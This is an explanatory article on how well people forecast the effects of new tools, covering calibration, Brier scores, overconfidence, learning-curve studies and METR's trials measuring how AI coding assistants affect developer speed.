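# How well people predict the effects of technologies they are learning to use, and why they change their minds

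## What does it mean to predict a technology's effects well?

In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing software on their own, "just don't work". Three months later, agents were doing about 80% of his coding, The Decoder reported in *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). Anyone who takes up a new tool has to make a similar guess, because they must decide whether to spend weeks learning it before they have evidence that it is worth the time. Psychologists have long studied how well people judge their own abilities, and by 1950 meteorologists had a way to score forecasts given as probabilities. Both lines of work apply to AI tools with little change.

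### Three different predictions

People often fail to distinguish between three predictions when they talk about a new tool. The first is how soon they will be good at using it. The second is how much it helps them now, in time saved or better work. The third is how the technology will develop and how it will affect jobs, prices and the way people work.

A user's learning and present benefit change with practice, even if the tool stays the same. A programmer in her first week with a coding agent writes clumsy instructions and checks every line, and she may be right that it slows her down. By the tenth week she knows which jobs to hand over, and she may be right that it speeds her up. Present benefit is also hard to observe, because a person who finishes a task with the tool doesn't see how long the task would have taken without it.

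A technology's course changes as the tool does, which can happen quickly, and one user's practice does not alter it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* names GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models that had not existed a year earlier. Yet in *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini remarked that many people he speaks with are very confident about where AI is going, and would have been equally confident five years before. Experts can also forecast badly. According to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The paper lists some reasons why experts go wrong: they share the same information, follow one another, or have a stake in the answer.

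A reversal means different things for different kinds of prediction. If someone says in March that a tool wastes her time and in June that it saves her time, both reports can be true for the month she made them. If she says in March that the tool will need ten years to become useful and it needs one, her forecast was badly wrong. Karpathy made both kinds of claim in October. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he already used coding agents daily, and that agents would need about a decade before they could stand in for an employee.

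### Calibration

One outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. If a person gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she had allowed a 30% chance of that. Judging her accuracy requires a series of forecasts, and the usual test is calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. By the definition in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements is right about 70% of the time.

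Suppose a software manager makes 80 yes-or-no predictions about new tools over two years ("the team will still use this in six months", "this will cut our testing time") and writes down a probability for each. Afterwards she sorts the predictions by probability.

| Probability she gave | Number of predictions | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
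| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

She is calibrated at 60% and 70% and overconfident above that. Things she called 80% likely happened slightly less often than things she called 70% likely. But the samples are small. A perfectly calibrated person who makes twenty predictions at 90% will, by chance, see fifteen or fewer come true about 4% of the time. Twenty forecasts are therefore modest evidence about someone's calibration, and a single public reversal is very weak evidence.

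Good calibration is also not enough. In the table, 54 of the 80 predictions came true, or about 68%. A colleague who answered "68%" to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but those answers would not have helped anyone decide which tool to buy.

### The Brier score

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced a single score that captures both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.9² = 0.81, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If the event happens, the same three forecasts score 0.01, 0.16 and 0.25.

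Moving from 60% to 90% thus gains 0.15 when the event happens and loses 0.45 when it does not, so the move pays only if the event is more than 75% likely. The general rule takes one line of algebra. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, her expected cost is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on the event, so the forecaster cannot change it. If her belief is correct, the term (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when she says what she believes. Someone who thinks an event 60% likely but says 90% to sound decisive worsens her own expected score from 0.24 to 0.33. Brier wrote that a person who tries to beat the score by giving only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, is "fooling nobody but himself", and he thought forecasters would soon learn this from experience.

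The manager's 80 forecasts average 0.228. Her colleague, who gave every tool a 68% chance, scored 0.219, which is better because lower scores are better. She could tell the tools apart to some degree and he did not try, but her overconfidence hurt her score more than her knowledge helped it. If she had said 65% where she said 80%, and 75% where she said 90%, she would have scored 0.216, slightly better than he did.

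Brier's own formula added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as those above for yes-or-no questions. In his worked example, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. Saying "30%" every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. Some papers still use his scale, on which a score of 0.3 equals 0.15 on the scale above.

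### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had used "overconfidence" to mean three different things. About 64% of the empirical studies they counted dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement.

Overestimation means expecting a better result than one gets, like a student who thinks she answered five quiz questions correctly when she answered three. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked one group of people to predict how long simple tasks, such as basic arithmetic or naming an Olympic medalist, would take with and without a chatbot, and timed other people doing them. The predictors expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds a task, but it saved 7.5. Their predictions for unaided work were close, at 99 seconds compared with an actual 93.7. Nearly all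 the error came from the assisted times, which they predicted would be 43.3 seconds but were 86.2. People can also overestimate their own performance when a tool does help them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI assistance raised performance by about 3 points while people overrated their own performance by about 4.

Overplacement means overestimating how well one does compared with others. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 973 American adults watch 18 short videos each and say which ones AI had made. Beforehand, participants placed themselves, on average, at about the 63rd percentile of American adults, when the average for any group is the 50th. Yet they predicted their own scores accurately on average, expecting 61.9% and getting 62.5%. So a group can judge its own performance well and still be wrong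 about how it compares. The overplacement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because participants compared themselves with American adults in general but the researchers ranked them against one another, and people who join online studies may be better than most at spotting AI video.

Overprecision means being surer than one's accuracy warrants. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, such as the lowest and highest plausible lengths of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the answer less than half the time. Statistical forecasts of technology can be overprecise too. *How predictable is technological progress?* cites several studies in which ranges based on how closely a model fitted past data were too narrow. Both pessimists and optimists can be overprecise. A manager may be too sure that a tool will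 never be any use to her team, or too sure that it will halve the team's work.

One of these errors can grow while another shrinks. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others, and to underestimate their performance on easy tasks but believe they did better. Students facing a quiz on native Amazon plants gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three. Changing how researchers ask the question makes it larger or smaller, but does not turn it into underprecision.

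### How far evidence should move a belief

Belief revision means changing a belief, or the confidence in it, after new evidence. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the change that the evidence justifies. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false.

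A designer wonders whether a new AI tool speeds up her usual work. Two of the last ten tools she tried did. That base rate, the frequency in similar past cases, gives her a starting belief of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. She then times a typical job with the tool and finishes much faster than normal. She estimates that this would happen 60% of the time if the tool helped and 20% of the time if it did not, because some jobs go well anyway. Multiplying her starting odds by the likelihood ratio, 60/20 = 3, gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7, about 43%.

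The conclusion depends heavily on the starting belief. A colleague who sees the same result and accepts the same ratio, but began 95% sure that the tool was useless, goes from odds of 1 to 19 that it is useful to odds of 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. If his 95% was overprecise, he will stay wrong for longer than he needs to.

How the evidence reached the designer also matters. Suppose she tried the tool on ten jobs and remembered only the best one. Almost any tool will produce one good result in ten, so she would be nearly as likely to have that memory if the tool were useless as if it helped. The ratio is then close to 1, and her belief should hardly change.

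Even people who update correctly, without vanity, can make errors that look like overconfidence, and Moore and Healy use this to explain how people misjudge themselves on hard and easy tasks. Suppose a student expects 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is hard and she gets 2. She senses that it went badly, but because that feeling is unreliable, a sensible estimate of her score lies between 5 and 2, perhaps at 3. She knows even less about how her classmates did, so her estimate for them stays nearer to 5, perhaps at 4. She therefore overestimates her own score and also thinks she did worse than the rest of the class, although they averaged 2 as well. If the same holds for tools, people who take up one that is harder to master than they expected should overrate their own skill but think other users are ahead of them.

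The video study found a similar pattern, with people's expectations differing much less than their results. The worst-scoring quarter of participants had expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the best quarter had expected 64% and got 82%. Much of the bottom quarter's shortfall may have been bad luck that no one could have predicted, rather than a lack of skill they failed to recognize. With only 18 videos each, luck alone would spread people's scores by about 11 percentage points (one standard deviation, the typical distance from the average), and the actual spread was about 14.

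People who use Bayes' rule still have to judge the likelihood ratio for themselves, and a programmer who is proud of writing code by hand may judge it to be 1 when a neutral colleague judges it to be 3. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence differently because of what one wants to be true. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reserves the term for cases where the wish for a particular conclusion outweighs the wish to be accurate. According to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer.

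## How well do people predict how fast they will learn a new tool?

Someone learning a new tool can correctly predict how well their first attempts will go but misjudge how fast they will improve, or the reverse. *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* (Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein, 2011) measured both kinds of prediction. In most of its six experiments, people predicted their own scores at an unfamiliar skill, tried it, and then predicted again.

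### Before and after the first attempt

In mirror tracing, a classic laboratory task, a person draws a shape while seeing it only in a mirror. Billeter and colleagues asked 48 people to draw an unbroken line in the gap between two five-pointed stars, one inside the other. Anyone who touched an edge had to discard the drawing and start again. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct drawing over four five-minute rounds. They had a reason to predict carefully, because in each round they had a one-in-six chance of losing 25 cents for every drawing by which their prediction was off.

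Participants read the instructions for two minutes and predicted their scores for all four rounds. Then they tried the task for two minutes and predicted again.

| Average number of correct drawings | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Gain from round 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted before trying | 8.54 | 10.58 | 12.23 | 13.65 | 5.11 |
| Predicted after a two-minute trial | 4.60 | 5.83 | 6.96 | 7.94 | 3.34 |
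| Actual | 5.81 | 10.27 | 14.35 | 17.25 | 11.44 |

Before a trial, people overestimated their first-round score by almost half. After the trial, they slightly underestimated that score and underestimated their fourth-round score by more than nine drawings. Before the trial, they predicted less than half of their actual improvement, and afterwards they predicted less than a third of it.

The trial made the forecasts worse overall. Before the trial, the group expected to make 45 drawings across the four rounds. Afterward they expected 25, and they made 48. The first forecast was nearly right because people overestimated how well they would start and underestimated how much they would improve, and the two errors cancelled out. In later experiments, two more groups, of 25 and 47 people, also did mirror tracing. Their first forecasts were within 8% of the actual total, and their forecasts after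 the trial were about half of it. These are averages, and individual forecasts were much less accurate.

After two minutes of practice, a learner knows how hard a task is at the start but little about how quickly it gets easier, because judging that takes at least two measurements with some practice between them. Her experience of learning other skills is still her best guide to how fast she will improve, and the trial gave participants little reason to change predictions based on such experience. Yet they cut the improvement they expected by about a third.

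They predicted again after each round, and by the fourth round they were accurate, expecting 17.33 drawings and making 17.25. This was partly because their learning slowed down. They expected to gain 2.3, 2.9 and 3.0 drawings from one round to the next, but gained 4.5, 4.1 and 2.9.

The evidence that people underrate their improvement is much stronger than the evidence that they underrate their next score. For the first round after the trial, the paper reports a test statistic of 54 for the error in predicted scores, but the average and spread it gives for that error imply about 5.3. An error that large would still arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

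### Shirts and keyboards

Overconfidence can also persist after a first try. Billeter and colleagues showed 82 students a 40-second video of a quick, unfamiliar way to fold a T-shirt, then played it again while the students practiced. Students who received no advice about their predictions expected to need 53 seconds to fold two shirts before they practiced and 62 seconds afterwards, but they took 145 seconds. The researchers suspect that the practice was too short for anyone to attempt the fold repeatedly. After the first timed round, these students became too pessimistic, predicting 54 seconds for the second round and taking 43.

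These students also underrated their improvement, but mainly because they did not foresee how slow they would be at first. Before practicing, they predicted that they would need 27 seconds by the fifth round, close to the 23 they actually needed. The mirror tracers, after their trial, misjudged their final performance, which is the more harmful mistake for someone deciding whether to continue.

A third task was typing on a Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently from a standard one. Students predicted they would type 32 words in the first round and typed 17. For the second round they predicted about 20 and typed about 22. A separate group that made no prediction until after the first round also guessed about two words too low, so the early optimism had not caused the later pessimism. The evidence for this pessimism is much weaker than the evidence for the initial overconfidence,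 because the two-word gap is statistically significant only in a test that counts errors in one direction.

Early difficulty also lowered what people would pay. Thirty-three students stated what a Dvorak keyboard was worth to them before and after typing on one, under rules that gave them a financial reason to answer truthfully. The average fell from $8.30 to $6.58. Billeter and colleagues attribute the drop to pessimism about learning. But if these students started with the same expectations as the earlier ones, they also found that they typed about half as fast as they had expected, which is a sound reason to pay less. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it did not include a comparison product that required no skill.

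None of the six experiments observed anyone giving up. Billeter and colleagues instead cite a doctoral dissertation, which reports that people try to operate new electronic goods for an average of 20 minutes before they quit, and that half of the products they return as defective work properly. If these figures are right, many people quit when their forecasts are most pessimistic. The figures do not show how many would have been glad they persisted.

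### The shape of a learning curve

People usually improve fastest at the start, and this is why early pessimism can be so costly. The power law of practice describes the pattern. If the first attempt at a task takes time *T*, the *n*th attempt takes

*T* × *n*^(−*b*),

where a larger *b* means faster learning. Each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same percentage. For scores, which rise with practice, the exponent is positive. In the first mirror-tracing experiment, the curve 6.00 × *n*^0.77 gives 6.0, 10.2, 14.0 and 17.4 drawings, close to the actual scores. It is only a rough guide to any one person's progress, since averaging many people's results can produce a power law even if each person's own curve has a different shape.

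Billeter and colleagues explain the pessimism by projection bias, a term from Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. People with this bias foresee the direction in which they will change but underestimate how far. The evidence behind the term concerns tastes. In one study by Read and van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later, at a time of day when they would be full. Of those who were hungry when they chose, 42% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. Loewenstein and colleagues express the bias as

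predicted future = (1 − α) × true future + α × present,

where α is 0 for a person who predicts correctly and 1 for a person who expects no change.

A moderate bias in predicting improvement can produce a very large error in predicting when a new tool will become faster than the old method. Suppose an analyst needs 35 minutes to write a report by her usual method. With a new tool the first report takes 60 minutes, and each doubling of practice cuts that time by 20%. The second report takes 48 minutes, the fourth 38 and the eighth 31. The tool becomes faster than her usual method on the sixth report. Now suppose that after the first report she foresees only half of her improvement (α = 0.5). She expects the eighth report to take 45 minutes, and she expects to write about 260 reports before the tool is faster. If she believes that forecast, she will stop using the tool. The error is so large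 because learning curves flatten, so a small error in the predicted time per report becomes a large error in the predicted number of reports. The mirror tracers were more pessimistic than this analyst, since after their trial they foresaw only 29% of their improvement.

### Why learners underrate their improvement

Billeter and colleagues think that learners who are still struggling with a task fail to imagine how easy it will feel later. At first they have to think about each movement, but with practice the movements become automatic and leave attention free for other things.

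In the sixth experiment, 47 people rated the difficulty of mirror tracing on a seven-point scale. They rated it 5.7 after their first experience, predicted a rating of 5.0 for the fourth round, and gave it 4.2 when they reached that round. They foresaw about half of the change, and the same was true of their ratings of mental effort, thought and concentration. People's errors in predicting effort had a correlation of 0.41 with their errors in predicting their scores. This does not show that misjudging effort causes bad forecasts, because people who have just done well may rate a task as easier for that reason alone. Participants also did not reliably mispredict how hard it would be to hold a conversation or remember a nine-digit number while tracing, which is a more direct test of whether a skill has become automatic.

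Billeter and colleagues cite a study by Pamela Hinds in which experts predicted novices' performance less accurately than people of intermediate skill did. Hinds suggested that the experts had forgotten how hard the early stage was. A colleague who mastered a tool long ago may therefore be bad at predicting how long a beginner will take to learn it.

Another explanation, which Billeter and colleagues mention but did not test, is that people start from their latest result and adjust too little. Experiments on memory support it. Koriat, Sheffer and Ma'ayan (2002), in *Comparing Objective and Subjective Learning Curves*, combined data from 196 people who repeatedly studied lists of word pairs and took a test on them, for up to four rounds. After studying each pair, they estimated the chance that they would remember it. In the first round they predicted 55.8% and remembered 52.6%. In later rounds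 they predicted 69.4% on average and remembered 81.0%. Koriat and colleagues call this underconfidence with practice.

The pattern persisted when the researchers told people whether each answer was right, paid them more for correct answers, or let them study for as long as they liked. It also held for pairs that people had already remembered once. In the second round, they predicted an 82% chance of remembering these pairs and remembered 97% of them. With practice, people got better at telling which pairs they would remember and which they would forget, but their calibration got worse.

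Moore and Healy's account of hard and easy tasks suggests a simpler explanation, that practice makes a task easier and people underestimate themselves on easy tasks. Koriat and colleagues tested this by sorting the pairs into hard and easy using independent measures. People were slightly overconfident in the first round and underconfident later, to the same degree for both kinds. When the researchers instead sorted the pairs by how many people had remembered them, people were more overconfident about the hard pairs at first, but that method is less trustworthy because it uses the same results to define difficulty and to measure the error.

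Learners also fail to apply what they know about practice. Kornell and Bjork (2009), in *A Stability Bias in Human Memory*, ran 12 experiments in which they told people that they would study a list between one and four times. People predicted little or no gain from the extra study, although they learned a great deal from it and said, when asked directly, that studying leads to learning. Kornell, Rhodes and colleagues (2011), in *The Ease of Processing Heuristic and the Stability Bias*, found that people expected to remember words better when they were printed in larger type, though type size did not affect their memory. People hardly changed their predictions when given further chances to study, which did improve their memory.

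This failure to apply a known fact may explain why the mirror tracers expected too little improvement even before they tried the task. The other two accounts cannot explain this, because the tracers had no struggle to project into the future and no latest result to start from.

### Warnings that barely helped

If people know that practice works but do not use that knowledge, reminding them might help. Billeter and colleagues tested this twice. In the T-shirt experiment, they told about half the students that people greatly overestimate how well they will do before they practice and underestimate it once they have started. These students then completed two sentences to show that they had understood. The warned students were no more accurate than the others. They predicted that the second round would take them 68 seconds, and it took 48.

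The third experiment tested a stronger warning on 25 mirror tracers, who predicted their scores, heard the warning, and predicted again. Before the trial, the warning lowered their first-round forecast from 12.6 drawings to 11.5, but they made only 8.3. After the trial, they expected to make 9.4 drawings in the fourth round. When the researchers reminded them that people at this stage predict too low, they raised the forecast to 9.5, but they made 24.2. Several said afterwards that they had already allowed for the effect in their earlier prediction.

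The warning gave the direction of the error but not its size, so nobody could have worked out from it that the forecast should be multiplied by about 2.6. Billeter and colleagues did not test a warning that included earlier learners' scores.

People may also trust their own experience more than a report about others. Hoch (2002), in *Product Experience Is Seductive*, argues that people learn less from using a product than they think. Using a product is vivid and, unlike an advertisement, does not seem to come from someone with something to sell. But users rarely see what would have happened with another product or with more practice. The essay relies on other people's studies and reports no new data, but its argument is consistent with the behavior of the mirror tracers, who gave two minutes of their own failure more weight than a sentence about everyone else.

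### Features that people buy and then ignore

People can be too optimistic about a new feature when they buy it before learning to use it. In *A Tale of Two Judgments*, Zhao, Meyer and Han taught business students a simple arcade game with one set of controls, either buttons or scroll bars. After 15 practice games, some students could use points to buy a version with both sets before playing 15 more games for money. Of the 68 students who had this choice, 57 bid enough to buy it, and the buyers' bids averaged 401 points. Their scores then improved by 129 points less than those of students who kept the original version.

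Buyers who had trained on scroll bars or reliable buttons used the new control only about 20% of the time in the first three games for money, when experimenting would have taught them most, and eight of them never used it. Zhao and colleagues think buyers compared the score they imagined getting with the new version to their current score on the old one, and overlooked that they would have kept improving on the old one. Underestimating their own learning can therefore lead people to overrate a new tool as well as to overestimate its difficulty.

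Some students had trained on buttons that often failed, and they needed the new control, scroll bars. Scroll bars were hard to learn, but students who trained on them raised their average score from 32 points in the first three games to 78 in the last three. The average score with the faulty buttons never exceeded 50. Among the students who had trained on the faulty buttons and then bought the scroll bars, about half came to use the scroll bars more than 80% of the time. The other half wrongly decided that the scroll bars were no better and went back to the buttons. This is the closest Billeter and colleagues' experiments come to showing that people abandon a better tool because it is hard at first.

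People can predict their use of a feature accurately and still bid too much for it. In a second experiment, 90 new students made forecasts before they bid. On average, they expected to use the new control 40.4% of the time in the first three games for money, and they actually used it 38.2% of the time. But their bids bore little relation to their forecasts. Thirty-eight of them expected the new version to bring no gain in score, yet they offered 330 points for it on average. In a third experiment, two free trial games did not lower the bids, whereas trying the Dvorak keyboard did lower the price people put on it. This is possibly because the new control left the old one in place, so a student who disliked it lost nothing by having it, while a typist has to give up the layout she knows to use Dvorak.

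Thompson, Hamilton and Rust found a related change of mind in 2005 with digital media players. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006), 66% of people preferred the model with the most features when they judged by the features alone. In a later study, in which people used the players, 56% preferred a simpler one. CBS News reported that the students expected the extra features to make the players harder to use and chose them anyway, so they had not misjudged the difficulty. Their preference for simplicity came after a short session, when a complicated player is hardest to use, so it may overstate how much they would prefer a simpler player after a month.

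### From short tasks to AI tools

All of these tasks were short, and the tools didn't change. Billeter and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only motor skills. The memory experiments extend the finding to memorizing word pairs, but that is still very different from learning to work with an AI system. Even for studying, results vary. *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback*, a study of an introductory biology course, notes that some earlier research found that practice tests made students' judgments of their own learning more accurate, while other research found the opposite.

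Learning an AI tool may also begin differently. Billeter and colleagues expect the usual drop in confidence after a first trial when a task looks easy but turns out to be hard. They suggest that a first trial should raise confidence if the task proves easier than it looks. A chatbot answers a beginner's first question fluently, and she finds out only later how hard it is to spot its mistakes or give it a long job. Her first forecast might then seem right for the first hour and prove wrong only in the second week.

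The tool will probably also have changed by then. A programmer who tries a coding agent and gives up has to predict both her own improvement and the agent's. If she underestimates both, her forecast will be further off than a mirror tracer's. But a new version may also make some of what she learns less useful, such as tricks for working around a fault that no longer exists, and the power law doesn't account for that.

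The mirror tracers counted their drawings every five minutes, and by the fourth round their forecasts were accurate. Few people count anything comparable when they use AI to write a report or a program, so a bad early forecast may last much longer.

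## Can people tell how much a tool is speeding them up?

A programmer who uses an AI assistant never sees how long the same job would have taken without it, so measuring how much it helps means comparing many jobs done with the tool to many similar jobs done without it. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a comparison with professional programmers in 2025. It also asked them, before and after, how they thought the tool affected their work.

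### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random, job by job, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

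The developers completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each, between February and June 2025. They could use AI on 136 of them.

| | Effect of allowing AI on the time a job takes | Time for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the jobs | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
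| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

METR (2026) later reported a confidence interval for the slowdown, meaning the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, of 2% to 39%. The true slowdown for these developers may therefore have been close to zero. The evidence that they misjudged the effect is much stronger than the evidence of a slowdown, because even a 2% slowdown is 22 points away from the 20% saving they believed in. The measured times that contradicted their estimate came from their own reports of how long they had spent on each job.

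They were reasonably good at telling long jobs from short ones, but they were wrong about how AI would change the time either kind took. Their predictions of how long each job would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual time when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

The outside experts had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate forecast. They were further off than the developers, but they had good reasons to expect the tools to save time. Becker and colleagues list six earlier studies of AI coding tools, which all found gains of 21% to 65%. Three used tasks made up for the study, and the other three measured output, such as lines of code, which can rise without anyone finishing sooner. A forecast based on these studies would have been close to the experts' figure. The studies were a poor guide to this trial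 because its developers were veterans working on huge projects they knew well.

Several things slowed these experienced developers down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away and doing the job himself. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows programmers in general, since people starting a small project or working in unfamiliar code might have gained a lot. The models the developers used are also several generations old now. The trial is still the best evidence on whether people can tell how much a tool helps them, because it recorded both the developers' beliefs and their results on the same tasks.

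### The same error on five-minute tasks

People make a similar error on much easier work. Yu and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,691 American adults in all. Participants who made predictions expected a chatbot to save 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved only 7.5, a difference that could have been due to chance. On the easier version of each task, such as adding 27 and 56 rather than seven numbers, people with the chatbot took 70 seconds and people without it took 60.

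Yu and colleagues found that participants spent longer writing a request to the chatbot (48.7 seconds) than reading and using its response (37.6 seconds), even though they copied 41% of the requests from the instructions. The predictors seem to have considered the answer but left out most of the time it takes to ask for it. Their optimism was specific to AI, as people asked about help from another, highly intelligent participant expected to save only about 11 seconds.

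People accurately predicted how much effort a task would take with the chatbot but overestimated the effort it would take without it. On a seven-point scale, they predicted an effort of 1.76 with the chatbot, and those who used it reported 1.74. They predicted 2.66 for the unaided task, but those who did it reported 2.36. They also underestimated how long the task would take with AI, and both mistakes made the chatbot look better than it was.

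Using the chatbot did not correct these beliefs. In the third experiment, some people had to do two tasks with AI and others had to do them alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks, with or without AI as they chose. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% of those who had started alone. On average, both groups agreed that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, but the group that had started with AI agreed less strongly, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Their beliefs were less accurate, since people who chose AI for these tasks took seven seconds longer.

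That is a small shift, and Yu and colleagues measured it immediately, so it may not last. Habit may also explain part of the rise in AI use. Every task took under five minutes to do alone, so there was little time to save, whereas a minute of typing hardly matters in an afternoon's work. Mostly different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the experiments show the average error but not which individuals were wrong. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an older model. A newer one would answer better, but participants would still have to type the request and read the reply.

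### Why using a tool does not correct the belief

The developers in METR's study each did about 30 hours of work, a little over half of it with AI allowed, and they could stop using AI whenever it slowed them down. If they had noticed the slowdown, they should have been no slower with AI allowed than without it. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown. The developers' estimate of the time AI saved them fell only from 24% before the study to 20% after it.

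The simplest explanation is that the developers never did the same job both with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the two directly. A typical developer did eight or nine jobs with AI allowed and seven without it. If her jobs typically differ in length by a factor of two in either direction, chance alone would throw off her comparison by a factor of about 1.4. That is enough to make a 20% saving look like a slowdown, or a 19% slowdown look like a saving. Even if she had timed every job, she would have learned little about AI's effect until she had done many more of them.

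The evidence was weak, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it was reasonable for the developers to barely change their beliefs. A careful person in their position would also have been very unsure of her estimate. The trial doesn't show whether the developers were unsure, because the researchers asked them for a single number.

People may also judge how long a task took by how much effort it required. One developer told the researchers that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another said it made no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues think they must have been getting some real value from it. But people who believe that a tool saves them a fifth of their time will keep using it even if they are wrong, so their continued use doesn't show that it helped them. Yu and colleagues' experiments give more direct support. The chatbot lowered reported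 effort from 2.36 to 1.74 but barely changed the time, so anyone who judged speed by effort would have concluded that the chatbot made them faster.

Programmers often describe the benefit of AI as less effort. One respondent in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers twice, said dull mechanical jobs were "10x less effort" with an assistant. In both surveys, developers who reported a better experience of the work also rated their productivity higher. That fits the idea that people judge their speed by how the work feels, although being more productive may also make work more pleasant.

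People can distinguish how much they like a tool from how much time it saves them when asked about both. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of 2,898 engineers who answered questions about the coding assistant GitHub Copilot were satisfied with it, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. People are more likely to confuse the two when they have to give one overall impression, as developers did at the end of METR's study.

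A third possible source of error is that people may not count the time they spend waiting for the tool. Becker and colleagues labeled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings and analyzed the 84 hours that met their standards. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often. Waiting took up 4% of their time, and reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work took 9%.

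Four percent is far too little to explain an error of about 40 points, even if developers forgot all of it. The extra idle time may matter more, since someone who checks her messages while the assistant works may not return when it finishes. But nobody has tested whether people leave out this idle time when they estimate how long a job took, so this is the least supported of the three explanations. This explanation may become more important as agents work alone for longer. In METR's later experiment, some developers said they could not easily report how long a job took because they had worked on something else while the agent ran.

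### The jobs that went missing from the follow-up

That later experiment began in August 2025, with a larger group and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the experiment had given an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. Fifty-seven developers, including ten from the original trial, submitted more than 800 jobs. With AI allowed, jobs took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time.

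METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the study was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One wrote of the random assignment, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

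A made-up example shows how this lowers the estimate. A developer has ten jobs, each of which would take her two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on five of them and by 60% on the other five, an average saving of 35%. She doesn't want to risk having to do the 60% jobs by hand, so she submits only one of them, along with all five of the 10% jobs. The experiment assigns the six jobs at random and times them correctly, and the average saving comes out at 18%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the jobs she submitted, so the estimate leaves out the savings on the four she kept back.

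Suppose there is also a colleague who refuses to join the experiment, and AI cuts the time she spends on every job by 60%. The average saving for the two of them is 47.5%, but the experiment still shows 18%.

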